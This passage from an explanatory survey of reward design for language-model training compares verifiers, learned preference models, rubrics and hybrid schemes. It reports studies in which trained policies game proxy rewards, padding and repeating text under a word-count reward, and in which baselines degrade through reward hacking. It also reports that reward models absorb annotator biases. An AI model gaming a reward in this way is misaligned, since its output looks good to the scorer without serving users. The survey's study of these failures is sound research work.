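| Reward model | Preference pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
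| Skywork-Reward v0.2 | 80,000 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, larger data set | 40 million | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The last model has the best average in that comparison, 96.0. The best critique-writing model that Liu and colleagues list, a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 83.9. This shows that a model can do very well without critiques, but not that critiques are useless, because the models differ in training data as well as design.

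Benchmarks like these test how a reward model chooses among prepared answers, not what happens when a policy trains against its scores. Liu and colleagues found that when scores on the original RewardBench rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on newer tests did not reliably rise too.

### A written reward as evidence

The argument for learning extends even to rewards that people write. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there. They treat the formula as evidence about what the designer wanted in those situations, instead of as a definition of what to do everywhere. Their central assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

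$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto e^{\,b \,\times\, \text{true value of the behaviour it produces in training}}$$

The number $b$ represents how skilled the designer is assumed to be. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the reward the designer wrote.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so she never mentions lava, which the robot later encounters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the target earns 20 points, each step on dirt loses 1 point and Alice's formula gives lava a weight of 0. A short route crosses four squares of dirt and two of lava, and a long one crosses ten squares of dirt. A robot that takes the formula literally scores 16 on the short route and 10 on the long one, so it chooses the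 route through the lava.

Inverse reward design asks which other rewards Alice could have meant. If she had really preferred grass, her formula would have produced bad routes on the training map, so that reading is unlikely. But the training map contains no lava, and any lava weight would have led to the same routes there. Her formula is therefore no evidence about lava at all, and the robot should keep every possibility open:

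| Possible weight of lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | 56 | 10 |
| 0 | 16 | 10 |
| −20 | −24 | 10 |
| Average | 16 | 10 |
| Worst case | −24 | 10 |

A robot that maximises the average reward across the reward functions it considers possible still takes the short route through the lava, because averaging discards its uncertainty about which function is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot maximise its worst-case reward, and it goes round the lava.

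They tested the method on small grid maps that were 5% lava, and counted the runs in which the robot touched lava. The method reduced that number when the robot had a lava sensor. It also did so when the robot had no such sensor and Alice's reward was a linear function fitted to 1,000 raw sensor readings from the familiar terrains. Every method did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target before the reward was applied.

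The caution that keeps a robot away from unfamiliar lava also keeps it away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and it has to solve a planning problem during inference, which is feasible on a grid map but is a bottleneck for anything complex. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the best use of the uncertainty to be asking the designer a follow-up question, and in Alice's case one question about lava would be enough.

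### Many rewards fit the same choices

Critics of learned rewards point out that different reward functions can explain people's choices equally well, however many choices are collected, and that the fitting procedure picks one for reasons unrelated to what anyone wants. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with each kind of data. By their standard, an ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the right result in the designer's planned use.

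Several ambiguities pass this test. A learned score has no fixed zero point, but a constant added to the scores of all the answers to a prompt drops out when training subtracts the group's mean. The zero point does matter if a designer uses one cut-off score for all prompts. Comparisons of complete runs also cannot reveal a potential-based bonus that is equal at every starting point, but such bonuses never change the best policy. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change the best policy either. Under the KL-penalised objective, though, it has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so designers have to fix the scale. Christiano and colleagues did this by rescaling the network's rewards to a standard spread.

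Knowing only the order of outcomes is more dangerous. Suppose a courier values an early delivery at 10, an on-time delivery at 9 and a lost parcel at 0. A learned reward of 10, 1 and 0 puts them in the same order. A robot maximizing that reward has to choose between a slow road that always gets the parcel there on time and a fast one that gets it there early half the time and loses it otherwise. The slow road has a true expected value of 9 and the fast one 5, but under the learned reward they are worth 1 and 5, so the robot takes the fast road.

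Human error can solve this problem. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, they make more mistakes when two options are close, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind, between run fragments of every length, determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. Perfectly consistent judges would reveal less. But the proof depends heavily on people erring in just the way the formula assumes, and nobody has unlimited data. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based rewards, makes the same criticism of the theoretical guarantees for preference models.

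A change of environment is the other harmful case. Comparisons provide no information about events that could not happen in training, so if those events become possible later, their scores are arbitrary. Demonstrations determine the reward even less precisely. For example, if an action leads to outcome X or Y with equal chance, a reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for X and 0 for Y, so an expert's behaviour cannot distinguish them. In a new environment where the action always leads to Y, the first reward gives 1 and the second gives 0.

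Supporters can answer that writing a reward by hand doesn't remove the ambiguity. Alice's formula gave lava a definite weight, but that weight had nothing to do with what she wanted. Designers who learn the reward can at least collect more comparisons where they matter, including from several environments. Skalse and colleagues suggest using several environments to narrow the set of possible rewards. Combining different kinds of data from a single environment helps less, because most kinds leave similar ambiguities about the reward.

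### What annotators bring with them

The fitting procedure assumes that people's choices reflect the intended objective, but annotators may also favour long answers, or answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a case in which labelers were told only to make sure that summaries were accurate. They preferred sentences copied whole from the source, and the models learned to copy. The fitting had worked correctly, so more labels from the same people would only have taught the models this preference more precisely.

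The first remedy is better data. In the first stage of the Skywork project, annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run before judging it. Over eight rounds, the developers found pairs that the current reward model got wrong or was unsure about, and fetched similar pairs for labelling. They fetched eight new pairs for a wrong prediction and three for a correct but uncertain prediction of 0.69. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing how people had judged similar ones. The score on the hard cases of RM-Bench rose from 49.3 to 86.5, which suggests that such work can remove much of the bias towards style, though the project changed the amount and quality of the data at the same time. The second stage used no human labels, so any biases of the labelling models may have replaced those of the annotators. Success on standard tests also doesn't show that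 a reward model is free of other biases, as *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) warns.

Designers can also control for a bias, but only if they have noticed it and can measure it. For length, for instance, they can fit a separate term for word count alongside the main score, then leave that term out when they train the policy. Zhong and colleagues list length controls among the common fixes, along with causal methods that try to separate what makes an answer good from what merely accompanies good answers. Controlling for a bias can also remove something valuable, since some questions need a long answer.

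A third reply is to estimate how uncertain the reward model is. Christiano and colleagues trained several networks on different random samples of the same comparisons, then asked people to compare the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Disagreement can show where data are scarce, so a designer can collect more there or trust the score less. But it is poor at revealing biases that most annotators share. If nearly every annotator prefers the friendly answer with the wrong dose, the networks will learn to agree that it deserves a high score.

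## The case for combining them: how far each method reaches alone

A rule-based reward needs an answer that a program can check, while a learned reward model needs a supply of judgements to fit. Supporters of hybrid rewards argue that designers should use each method where it takes little effort and is accurate, and let the other cover the rest. Their main premise concerns scalability, the range of tasks a reward covers for a given amount of human work.

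### The share of questions a rule can check

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that 60.3% of real exam questions in mathematics had a single numerical answer that a simple rule can verify, compared with 45.4% across a mix of subjects that included medicine, law and civil engineering. Their mathematics questions came from Chinese educational websites for school pupils, where reference answers often include explanations or cover several sub-questions. These answers averaged 34 words at elementary level and 54 at high school, compared with one word in GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems.

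Both percentages depend on how the questions are written. The multi-subject questions were originally multiple choice, and Su and colleagues removed the incorrect options to make them open-ended. If they had kept the options, a rule could have checked every answer, but it would also have rewarded lucky guesses. The count also makes rules look more widely applicable than they are, because it includes only questions with an objective reference answer. It leaves out requests such as comforting a friend or planning a holiday, which have no such answer.

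They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 30,000 of the mathematics questions. A strict rule, which rewarded answers containing the reference answer, raised accuracy from 43.4% to 57.2%. A softer rule, which gave partial credit for shared words, lowered it from 43.4% to 41.7%. When a 72-billion-parameter language model compared each answer with the reference, accuracy reached 62.7%. On the multi-subject questions, the strict rule raised accuracy from 15.0% to 24.2%, barely more than the 23.1% achieved by training the model to copy the reference answers. The same 72-billion-parameter model also graded the final test, which favours a policy trained on its rewards, although its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

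### What a learned model costs

*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general-purpose reward model that scores answers about images as well as text. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter network on 2.8 million preference pairs, using 64 Nvidia H100 chips. The pairs came from seven existing data sets, whose labelling others had already paid for. Christiano and colleagues needed only about 700 comparisons for a simulated robot because each of their reward models covered one task in one simulator.

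Although it was trained on 2.8 million preference pairs, the model picked the better answer only 50.3% of the time on a benchmark of paired coding answers, which is about chance level. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the absence of coding preferences from the training data.

A reward model that returns one number per answer takes the least compute to run. R1-Reward instead writes out its reasoning and compares two answers at a time. It needed 56 comparisons to rank eight answers because it judged every pair in both orders. Zhang and colleagues found that waiting for these comparisons took up a substantial part of the training time.

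Designers may also have to refresh the model as the policy drifts from the outputs it was fitted to. The verifier that Su and colleagues built suggests the scale of that work. While a policy trained on 40,000 questions, they saved its four answers to each question and the 72-billion-parameter model's verdict on whether each answer matched the reference. They then fitted a model a tenth of the size to these 160,000 verdicts. This took no new human labels, because the larger model only had to compare each answer with its reference. A designer who repeated the process whenever the policy changed would need a similar number of verdicts each time. Without reference answers, those verdicts would have to come from people or from a judge working unaided.

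### Rubrics written for each prompt

Language models can extend written rules to questions that have no single checkable answer. One method is to write a separate rubric for every prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o or o3-mini read a reference answer and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers turned these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A grader then decides whether an answer meets each criterion $j$, which gives $c_j = 1$ or $0$, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

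$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

An ordinary verifier is the special case with one criterion. Pitfalls are worded positively, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

Take the invented medicine question again, with a three-line rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | A: correct, curt | B: correct, friendly | C: wrong, very friendly | D: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct maximum dose | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
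| Avoids stating a wrong dose | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has a friendly tone | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

The order is now B, A, D, C, which neither the single rule nor the learned model produced. This order depends on the grader recognising a wrong dose. Gunjal and colleagues therefore want each criterion to be self-contained, which here means naming the dose so that a grader without medical knowledge can check it.

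They also gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for one mark from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, which they found easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. However, the single mark gives up part of a rubric's advantage, because a network again decides how much each criterion counts.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o mini as the grader. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the single-mark version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on marks given without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more convincing because HealthBench resembles the training task and GPT-4o mini graded both. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for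 each prompt.

A further experiment separated the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The scores are for 1,000 HealthBench prompts held back from training:

| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Grader's mark, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Grader's mark with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
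| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as human ones, provided that the model was given a reference answer. A designer could therefore skip the most expensive labour, writing rubrics by hand, and collect one good answer per prompt instead. A verifier needs roughly the same data, but its reference answers have to be numbers or short expressions.

Rubrics can also help where a verifier already works. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), researchers have used them to penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The survey also cites an experiment that used verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open questions, and found that the combination beat either signal alone.

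### Reward code written by language models

A rubric needs a grader for every score, but in control tasks a language model can write the reward function as a program that runs without a neural network. The best-known example is Nvidia's Eureka, which Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) describe and try to improve in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. Eureka prompts GPT-4 with the simulator's source code to generate a batch of reward functions. It trains a policy on each, picks the best, and prompts GPT-4 for better versions, using data on how each term of the reward changed during training. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on most of the tasks tested.

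Eureka needs a person to write a fitness function, a measure of success that it uses to pick the best candidate. For a running robot, this could be average forward speed. The fitness function only has to rank finished policies, so it can be as simple as whether a drawer is open. The generated reward supplies the intermediate feedback that designers otherwise tune by trial and error.

Cardenoso and Caarls wanted to remove the human measure as well. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a plain-language description of the robot and its goal. Language models write the candidate rewards and the programs that evaluate them, and three of these programs vote on the winner. The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano, and compared the results with the simulator's default rewards.

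Averaged over the ten runs, both systems did worse than the default reward on all five tasks. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten runs beat the default on three: balancing a pole, making a four-legged robot run and opening a cabinet. But Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best run with measures they had written themselves, so the last step still relied on a human definition of success. They also chose it by its results on the test runs they report, which makes it look better than it would on new ones. The search also takes a lot of computation. Each run trains a policy for each of eight candidates in each of five rounds, so ten runs train about 400 policies per task.

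These methods differ in what people must provide and in where their coverage ends:

| Reward | What people supply | What scoring takes | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A reference answer or tests for each question | A text comparison or a program run | Answers that a program cannot check |
| Learned preference model | Hundreds or thousands of comparisons for one narrow task, millions for general use | One network pass per answer, or many for pairwise verdicts | Outputs unlike the training data |
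| Rubric with a grader | Ideally a reference answer for each prompt | Up to 20 verdicts per answer, or one overall mark | Prompts for which nobody can say what a good answer contains |
| Reward code written by a model | A description of the task and usually a measure of success | Simple arithmetic, after dozens of trial training runs | Tasks whose success does not show in measurements |

The limits fall in different places, so two methods together can cover tasks that neither covers alone.

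### How hybrid designs join the signals

Designs differ in how the two signals meet. Write $v$ for the rule's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and $r$ for the learned score. The sigmoid function $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$ squeezes a learned score into the range from 0 to 1. With the verdicts and scores from the original medicine example, the main designs give:

| Design | Procedure | A | B | C | D |
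|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Use $v$ if the prompt has a checkable answer, otherwise $r$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallback | Give 1 if $v = 1$, otherwise $\sigma(r)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Weighted sum | $w v + r$, here with $w = 2$ | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| Gate | $v + \sigma(r)$ | 1.55 | 1.73 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Constraint | $r - \lambda c$, where $c = 1$ for a wrong dose | 0.2 | 1.0 | $2.6 - \lambda$ | −1.0 |
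| Distillation | Use the rule to label training data, then fit $r$ again | Depends on the new fit | | | |

In a weighted sum, the designer has to know how widely the learned scores vary. With $w = 1$, the dangerous answer C would rank first, and both correct answers beat it only when $w$ is above 2.4. A gate avoids this problem because the rule sets the range of each answer's score. Here a failing answer always scores between 0 and 1 and a passing one between 1 and 2, so the learned model can only order answers within each group.

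With a constraint, the designer limits how often the policy may give a wrong dose, and the training program raises the penalty weight $\lambda$ for as long as the policy exceeds that limit. If the reward is a weighted sum instead, the designer sets the penalty and finds out after training how many wrong doses remain.

Distillation puts the rules into a learned model's training data. *AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) gives two examples. For DeepMind's dialogue system Sparrow, researchers wrote rules, human raters marked violations, and a model learned to predict the marks. Training the policy on this model together with a preference model reduced violations. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, written principles guide how answers are revised and compared, but never serve as a numerical reward. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, which use simple written propositions as inputs to a fitted linear score,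 sit between distillation and a weighted sum. A distilled rule can apply to any prompt and adds little computation to scoring, but nobody can trace a score back to the rule behind it.

### Routing and fallback in practice

In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) tested routing in a system called HARMO. A rule could check the answers to 16,192 of their 21,192 training questions about images, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers to the rest. Routing suits group-relative training because the policy's answers to a question are compared only with one another, and the same rule or reward model scores them all. The designer does not need to put the two kinds of score on a common scale to rank the answers correctly.

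The policy began to give short and often incomplete answers, so the researchers added a penalty for wrong answers that were shorter than the shortest correct one:

$$-\min\big(\max(\text{shortest correct length} - \text{length},\, 0),\; P_{\max}\big)$$

Here $P_{\max}$ caps the penalty. A short correct answer loses nothing. They also added a reward for following the required format.

For a policy with 3 billion parameters, the learned reward alone raised the average score on three mathematics benchmarks by 7.9% in relative terms. Routing alone raised it by 13.0%, routing with the format reward by 14.8%, and the full system by 16.0%. Replacing the reward model with an embedding model, which scores an answer by its similarity to a reference answer, lowered the gain to 11.7%. The embedding model has 22 million parameters, about 300 times fewer than the reward model.

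These results show that adding rules to a learned reward helps with mathematics, but Gulhane and Indurthi do not compare HARMO with a policy trained on rules alone, so the results don't show that the learned reward adds anything to the rules. The rules handled about three-quarters of the training questions, and nearly all the improvement was in mathematics. On two broader tests of academic knowledge, one of the full system's scores rose and the other fell, each by less than a point.

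Zhang and colleagues ran the missing comparison. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with a rule alone, with their BaseReward model alone, and with the fallback design, on prompts that all had reference answers. A sample of the results:

| Reward | Mathematics (MathVista) | Avoiding hallucination | Conversation (LLaVA-Wild) | Conversation (WildVision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.8 | 43.1 | 82.3 | 48.4 |
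| Rule alone | 63.1 | 46.3 | 80.3 | 46.4 |
| Learned model alone | 60.9 | 45.4 | 84.0 | 54.0 |
| Fallback | 64.3 | 47.5 | 85.0 | 54.0 |

The rule alone slightly worsened conversation and the learned model alone slightly worsened mathematics. The fallback improved both, and had the best or joint best score on eight of the nine measures. This supports the hybrid view better than HARMO does, because the comparison includes each signal on its own.

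The fallback beat the rule even in mathematics, probably in part because the learned model can still rank the answers when all eight attempts at a question fail. But because it grades wrong answers too, it can give one nearly the same score as a correct answer, as it does with answer C (0.93). Most margins in the experiment are only a point or two, so some may be due to chance.

### AutoRule: extracting rules from preferences

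The designs so far require someone to write the rules. Wang and Xiong instead had a language model extract rules from preference data, then added the rule-based score to an ordinary learned reward.

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 extracted 25 rules from 256 pairs of answers sampled from UltraFeedback, a data set whose preferences come from a language model. It received each pair with the preferred answer marked and reasoned about why that answer might be better. It then turned each chain of reasoning into statements that someone could check objectively. Finally, it merged duplicates, which typically cut the list to 1–2% of its original length. One rule is that the assistant should check answers against the context provided and avoid unsupported claims. Another is that it should balance thoroughness and brevity.

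The researchers tested each rule on pairs in which only one answer satisfied it, and counted how often that answer was the preferred one in the data set. It was preferred 85.5% of the time for the rule about unsupported claims and 66.6% for the rule about balance.

During training, a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers yes or no for each rule. A rule that doesn't apply counts as satisfied. The reward is

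$$r_{\text{total}} = \left(10 \times \frac{\text{rules satisfied}}{25} - 7.5\right) + r_{\text{learned}} - \text{KL penalty}$$

This is a weighted sum in which each rule is worth 0.4 points. The −7.5 cancels out of the advantage. The policy wrote only two answers per prompt, and with two answers the advantage formula gives the winner a fixed positive value and the loser a fixed negative value, however far apart their scores are. The rules and the learned model therefore jointly decide which answer wins, and the factor of 10 determines how large a gap in the learned score the rules can overturn.

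A verifier model scores rules less consistently than a program does. When Wang and Xiong gave the verifier the same question 100 times with random sampling on, an average of 83.6% of its replies agreed with the majority. They turned sampling off for training.

The experiments started from Llama-3-8B and compared AutoRule with policies trained on the same learned reward without rules. On UltraFeedback prompts, GPT-4o judged each trained policy's answers against those of the starting model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the answers were compared with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

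| Training | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval | Unadjusted win rate, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method (PPO) | 67.6% | 15.2% | 11.1% |
| Group-relative | 75.9% | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| Group-relative with length penalty | 76.1% | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| Group-relative with "length control" | 75.9% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| AutoRule | 77.2% | 21.6% | 18.6% |

AutoRule's gain on UltraFeedback is about one percentage point. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate is 28.6% higher in relative terms than the best baseline's. With a separate set of rules extracted from MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, it averaged 7.85 out of 10, compared with 7.68 for plain group-relative training. That gain came entirely from the second turn.

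Wang and Xiong also tested for reward hacking by training for two passes over the data and measuring win rates throughout. On UltraFeedback, AutoRule and the group-relative baselines started with similar win rates. After step 52, win rates fell for the plain baseline and the one with a length penalty, while AutoRule's stayed high.

### How much AutoRule's rules contributed

The baseline with length control did not decline on UltraFeedback either. It is the plain baseline with more cautious settings: a KL penalty five times as strong, a lower learning rate and less random sampling. Despite its name, it has no term for length. AutoRule kept the plain baseline's training settings, so its rules may have prevented the decline, but the more cautious settings achieved the same without rules.

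AutoRule led every baseline on AlpacaEval by about five percentage points after the second pass, but the researchers used only 128 questions for these checks. A win rate of about 20% on 128 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the lead is suggestive at best.

A bigger problem is that the verifier had to judge both whether an answer satisfied each rule and whether it did so concisely. A wordy answer could therefore lose credit on all 25 rules. This strongly encourages brevity, which helps on a length-controlled test.

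Wang and Xiong trained two reduced versions. The first, which lacked both the demand for concision and the scaling by a factor of 10, had a length-controlled win rate of 14.5%, slightly below the plain baseline. The second had a rate of 16.5%, about the same as the length-control baseline. The results table labels the second version as lacking only the demand for concision, but the text describes it as lacking only the scaling. On UltraFeedback, the reduced versions won 75.7% and 74.6% of comparisons, no better than the group-relative baselines.

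The rules still had some effect without these additions. The second reduced version had the highest unadjusted win rate of any version on AlpacaEval, at 21.6%, but this advantage disappeared after adjustment for length.

The wording of the rules seems to matter less than the demand for concision or the scaling. When the researchers extracted the rules from DeepSeek-R1's final explanations instead of its reasoning, the length-controlled win rate fell by about two points, to 19.7%. It fell by five to seven points when they removed the demand for concision or the scaling.

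Training a policy on the learned reward plus a single question about concision, weighted the same as the 25 rules together, would isolate the rules' contribution. Wang and Xiong do not report such a run. It would also take much less compute than AutoRule, which needs 25 verdicts per answer. One pass over the data took 15 hours with the rules and 4 hours with the learned reward alone.

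## Does a readable reward make trained behaviour predictable?

AutoRule's 25 rules are attractive partly because people can read them. A reward can be called "interpretable" because a person can read its criterion, predict the score of a given output, or predict what a policy will do after training. Even if a reward is easy to read and compute, people may not be able to predict the behaviour it produces in training.

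Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with a reward equal to the number of words in an answer divided by 100. Anyone can read this rule and work out that a 300-word answer scores 3. The model's answers grew from an average of 126 tokens to 351, as a reader of the rule would expect. But they also became more repetitive, with a measure of repeated four-word sequences rising from 0.05 to 0.32, and the share of sentences relevant to the question fell from 85.9% to 76.5%. In a second run, on different data, the trained model's score on a collection of ordinary language tasks fell from 34.9 to 7.4.

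The rule doesn't determine any of this because a thorough answer, a digression and one sentence repeated thirty times can each be 300 words long and score 3. A policy inherits the starting model's habits in anything the reward doesn't score, so anyone predicting the text would need to know that model well and know which long answers are likely to emerge first in training. An experienced engineer might have guessed that the policy would pad its answers, but only from knowing language models, because the rule doesn't favour padding over substance.

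### Rebuilding a learned reward from readable parts

Kim and Seo tried four rewards, starting with word count. Their experiment was a fairly direct test of whether a few readable features could replace an opaque learned reward model.

The second reward divides the word count by 100 and multiplies it by the share of three-word sequences that are unique. An answer has almost as many three-word sequences as words, so the result is roughly the number of different three-word sequences divided by 100. Repeating a paragraph no longer raises the reward, but adding a new paragraph on any topic does. The third reward therefore also multiplies by relevance, which a small neural network estimates by comparing the answer with the question.

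The final version separates open-ended questions, such as how to make a good first impression, from closed ones, such as how many films a series has:

$$r = \begin{cases} \text{length} \times \text{uniqueness} \times \text{relevance to the question} & \text{if open-ended} \\ \text{uniqueness} \times f(\text{relevance to a reference answer}) & \text{if closed} \end{cases}$$

The function $f$ rescales the relevance score to the same range as the length score. On closed questions, longer answers no longer earn more.

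Kim and Seo used StarlingRM-34B, a strong learned reward model, as a stand-in for the intended objective. Every 500 training steps, they scored the policy's answers to 805 prompts with both the readable reward and StarlingRM. They counted a readable reward as successful if the two scores rose together throughout training, as indicated by a rank correlation close to 1. The table gives their results for policies trained on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. The last column shows results from RewardBench, a separate test of whether each reward scores the better of two prepared answers higher.

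| Reward used in training | Rank correlation with StarlingRM | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Relevant sentences | Correct choices, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 15.9% | 85.9% | |
| Length | −0.66 | 16.9% | 76.5% | 52.2% |
| Length × uniqueness | 0.05 | 20.3% | 81.6% | 51.2% |
| Length × uniqueness × relevance | 0.86 | 23.2% | 84.8% | 45.4% |
| Final version | 0.99 | 23.4% | 85.1% | 59.5% |
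| UltraRM-13B (learned) | | 28.0% | 83.1% | 70.6% |
| StarlingRM-34B (learned) | | 29.1% | 85.3% | 85.1% |

When the reward was length alone, StarlingRM's score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, so a short trial run would have looked encouraging. The final version passed the test on both data sets. On the second data set, the policy trained on it won 37.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 34.1% for the policy trained on UltraRM and 44.0% for the one trained on StarlingRM. Its score on ordinary language tasks stayed at 34.9, while training on UltraRM lowered that score to 28.8 and training on StarlingRM lowered it to 17.3.

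The last column of the table is surprising because the third reward picked the better of two prepared answers less than half the time, yet training on it worked much better than training on length alone. This may be partly because RewardBench includes safety and reasoning questions, while Kim and Seo trained and tested their policies mainly for general helpfulness. Either way, how well a reward ranks prepared answers is a poor guide to the results of training on it.

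For general helpfulness, and with a starting model of this size, a readable formula recovered much of the benefit of the opaque reward model. The method still relied on learned models, with a neural network measuring relevance and GPT-4 sorting the questions into open and closed. The evaluation also used a learned model, and Kim and Seo acknowledge that it may not match what people want. They make no claim about safety or reasoning.

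Kim and Seo added the uniqueness term after a reward for length alone had produced repetition, and the relevance term after the first two terms had produced irrelevant text. They also found by trial that multiplying the features worked better than adding them. The readable reward helped them explain each failure once they had seen it, but they had to train policies to discover the failures.

### Inspecting a learned model from the outside

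A learned reward model has no formula to read, so researchers study how its scores respond to different text. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, asked which features of an answer a reward model pays for. They used Anthropic's public data set of 160,800 pairs of dialogues, in which people had marked the more helpful or harmless one. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every dialogue for 19 features. Two were "target" features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the data set was meant to teach. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive tone, which a model might learn by accident. The researchers then fitted a linear regression:

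$$\text{score} = \text{baseline for the prompt} + \sum_f \beta_f \times (1 \text{ if feature } f \text{ is present}) + \text{error}$$

They call each $\beta_f$ a feature imprint. It estimates how many points feature $f$ adds when the other features stay the same.

The researchers compared two versions of a small open reward model, one trained with this data set and one trained without it. The imprint of harmlessness was 2.09 with the data set and −0.85 without it, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence was 0.81 with the data set and 1.40 without it. On average, then, training on the data set had the effect its designers intended.

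Results for individual pairs were less consistent. In 26% of the pairs it had trained on, the model still gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected. In 8% of all pairs, the version without the data set had agreed with people and the trained version did not. Some of this is probably noise in the human choices. Where the model disagreed with the human label both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label in only 34% of the pairs it did not rate as equal. It rated 73% of all pairs as equal.

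Revel and colleagues also tested whether changing the text changed the scores. They had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style with the same meaning. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%, and tone was the only feature with a statistically significant effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the reward model would switch from right to wrong on that pair rose by 12 or 13%. These are small effects in a model of 435 million parameters, and the feature labels sometimes changed when a different language model assigned them. But the rewriting test is stronger evidence than the regression, because it changes the text instead of relying on features that happen to occur together.

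### Every possible one-word answer

Feature imprints can reveal only the features that researchers thought to label. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested every possible single-token answer to a question, so they didn't have to choose features. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2.

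A small Gemma-based model gave some of its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", but it put "blacks" near the bottom, among words for murder and sexual violence and within a tenth of a point of "killers". The researchers suspect that the preference data mention minority groups mostly in rejected answers, so a reward model trained to avoid harm learns to give low scores to the groups' names. Reading guidelines that tell annotators to prefer harmless answers would not reveal this.

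The models also disagreed with one another. Christian and colleagues compared them with human judgement using 1.8 million choices that visitors to a website had made between things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. Over more than 7,000 items, two reward models put a pair of items in the same order roughly 78% of the time on average, and a reward model agreed with the human ranking roughly 65% of the time. (These percentages are converted from the reported rank correlations, 0.55 and 0.29.) Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while another ranked "Sports bra" first. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, so the low agreement with them is weaker evidence than the disagreement among models that all do well on the same benchmark.

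The models made finer distinctions among positive words when asked for the best thing ever, and tended to make finer distinctions among negative words when asked for the worst. Someone reading the training objective would be unlikely to guess this effect of the wording. Some answers, such as "depends", scored well on both questions.

An exhaustive search, unlike a sample, identifies the highest-scoring one-token answer with certainty, but it doesn't show what a trained policy would write. Christian and colleagues examined the probabilities that fine-tuned language models gave to possible answers and found mostly common openings such as "The" and "A".

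### What a reward model inherits

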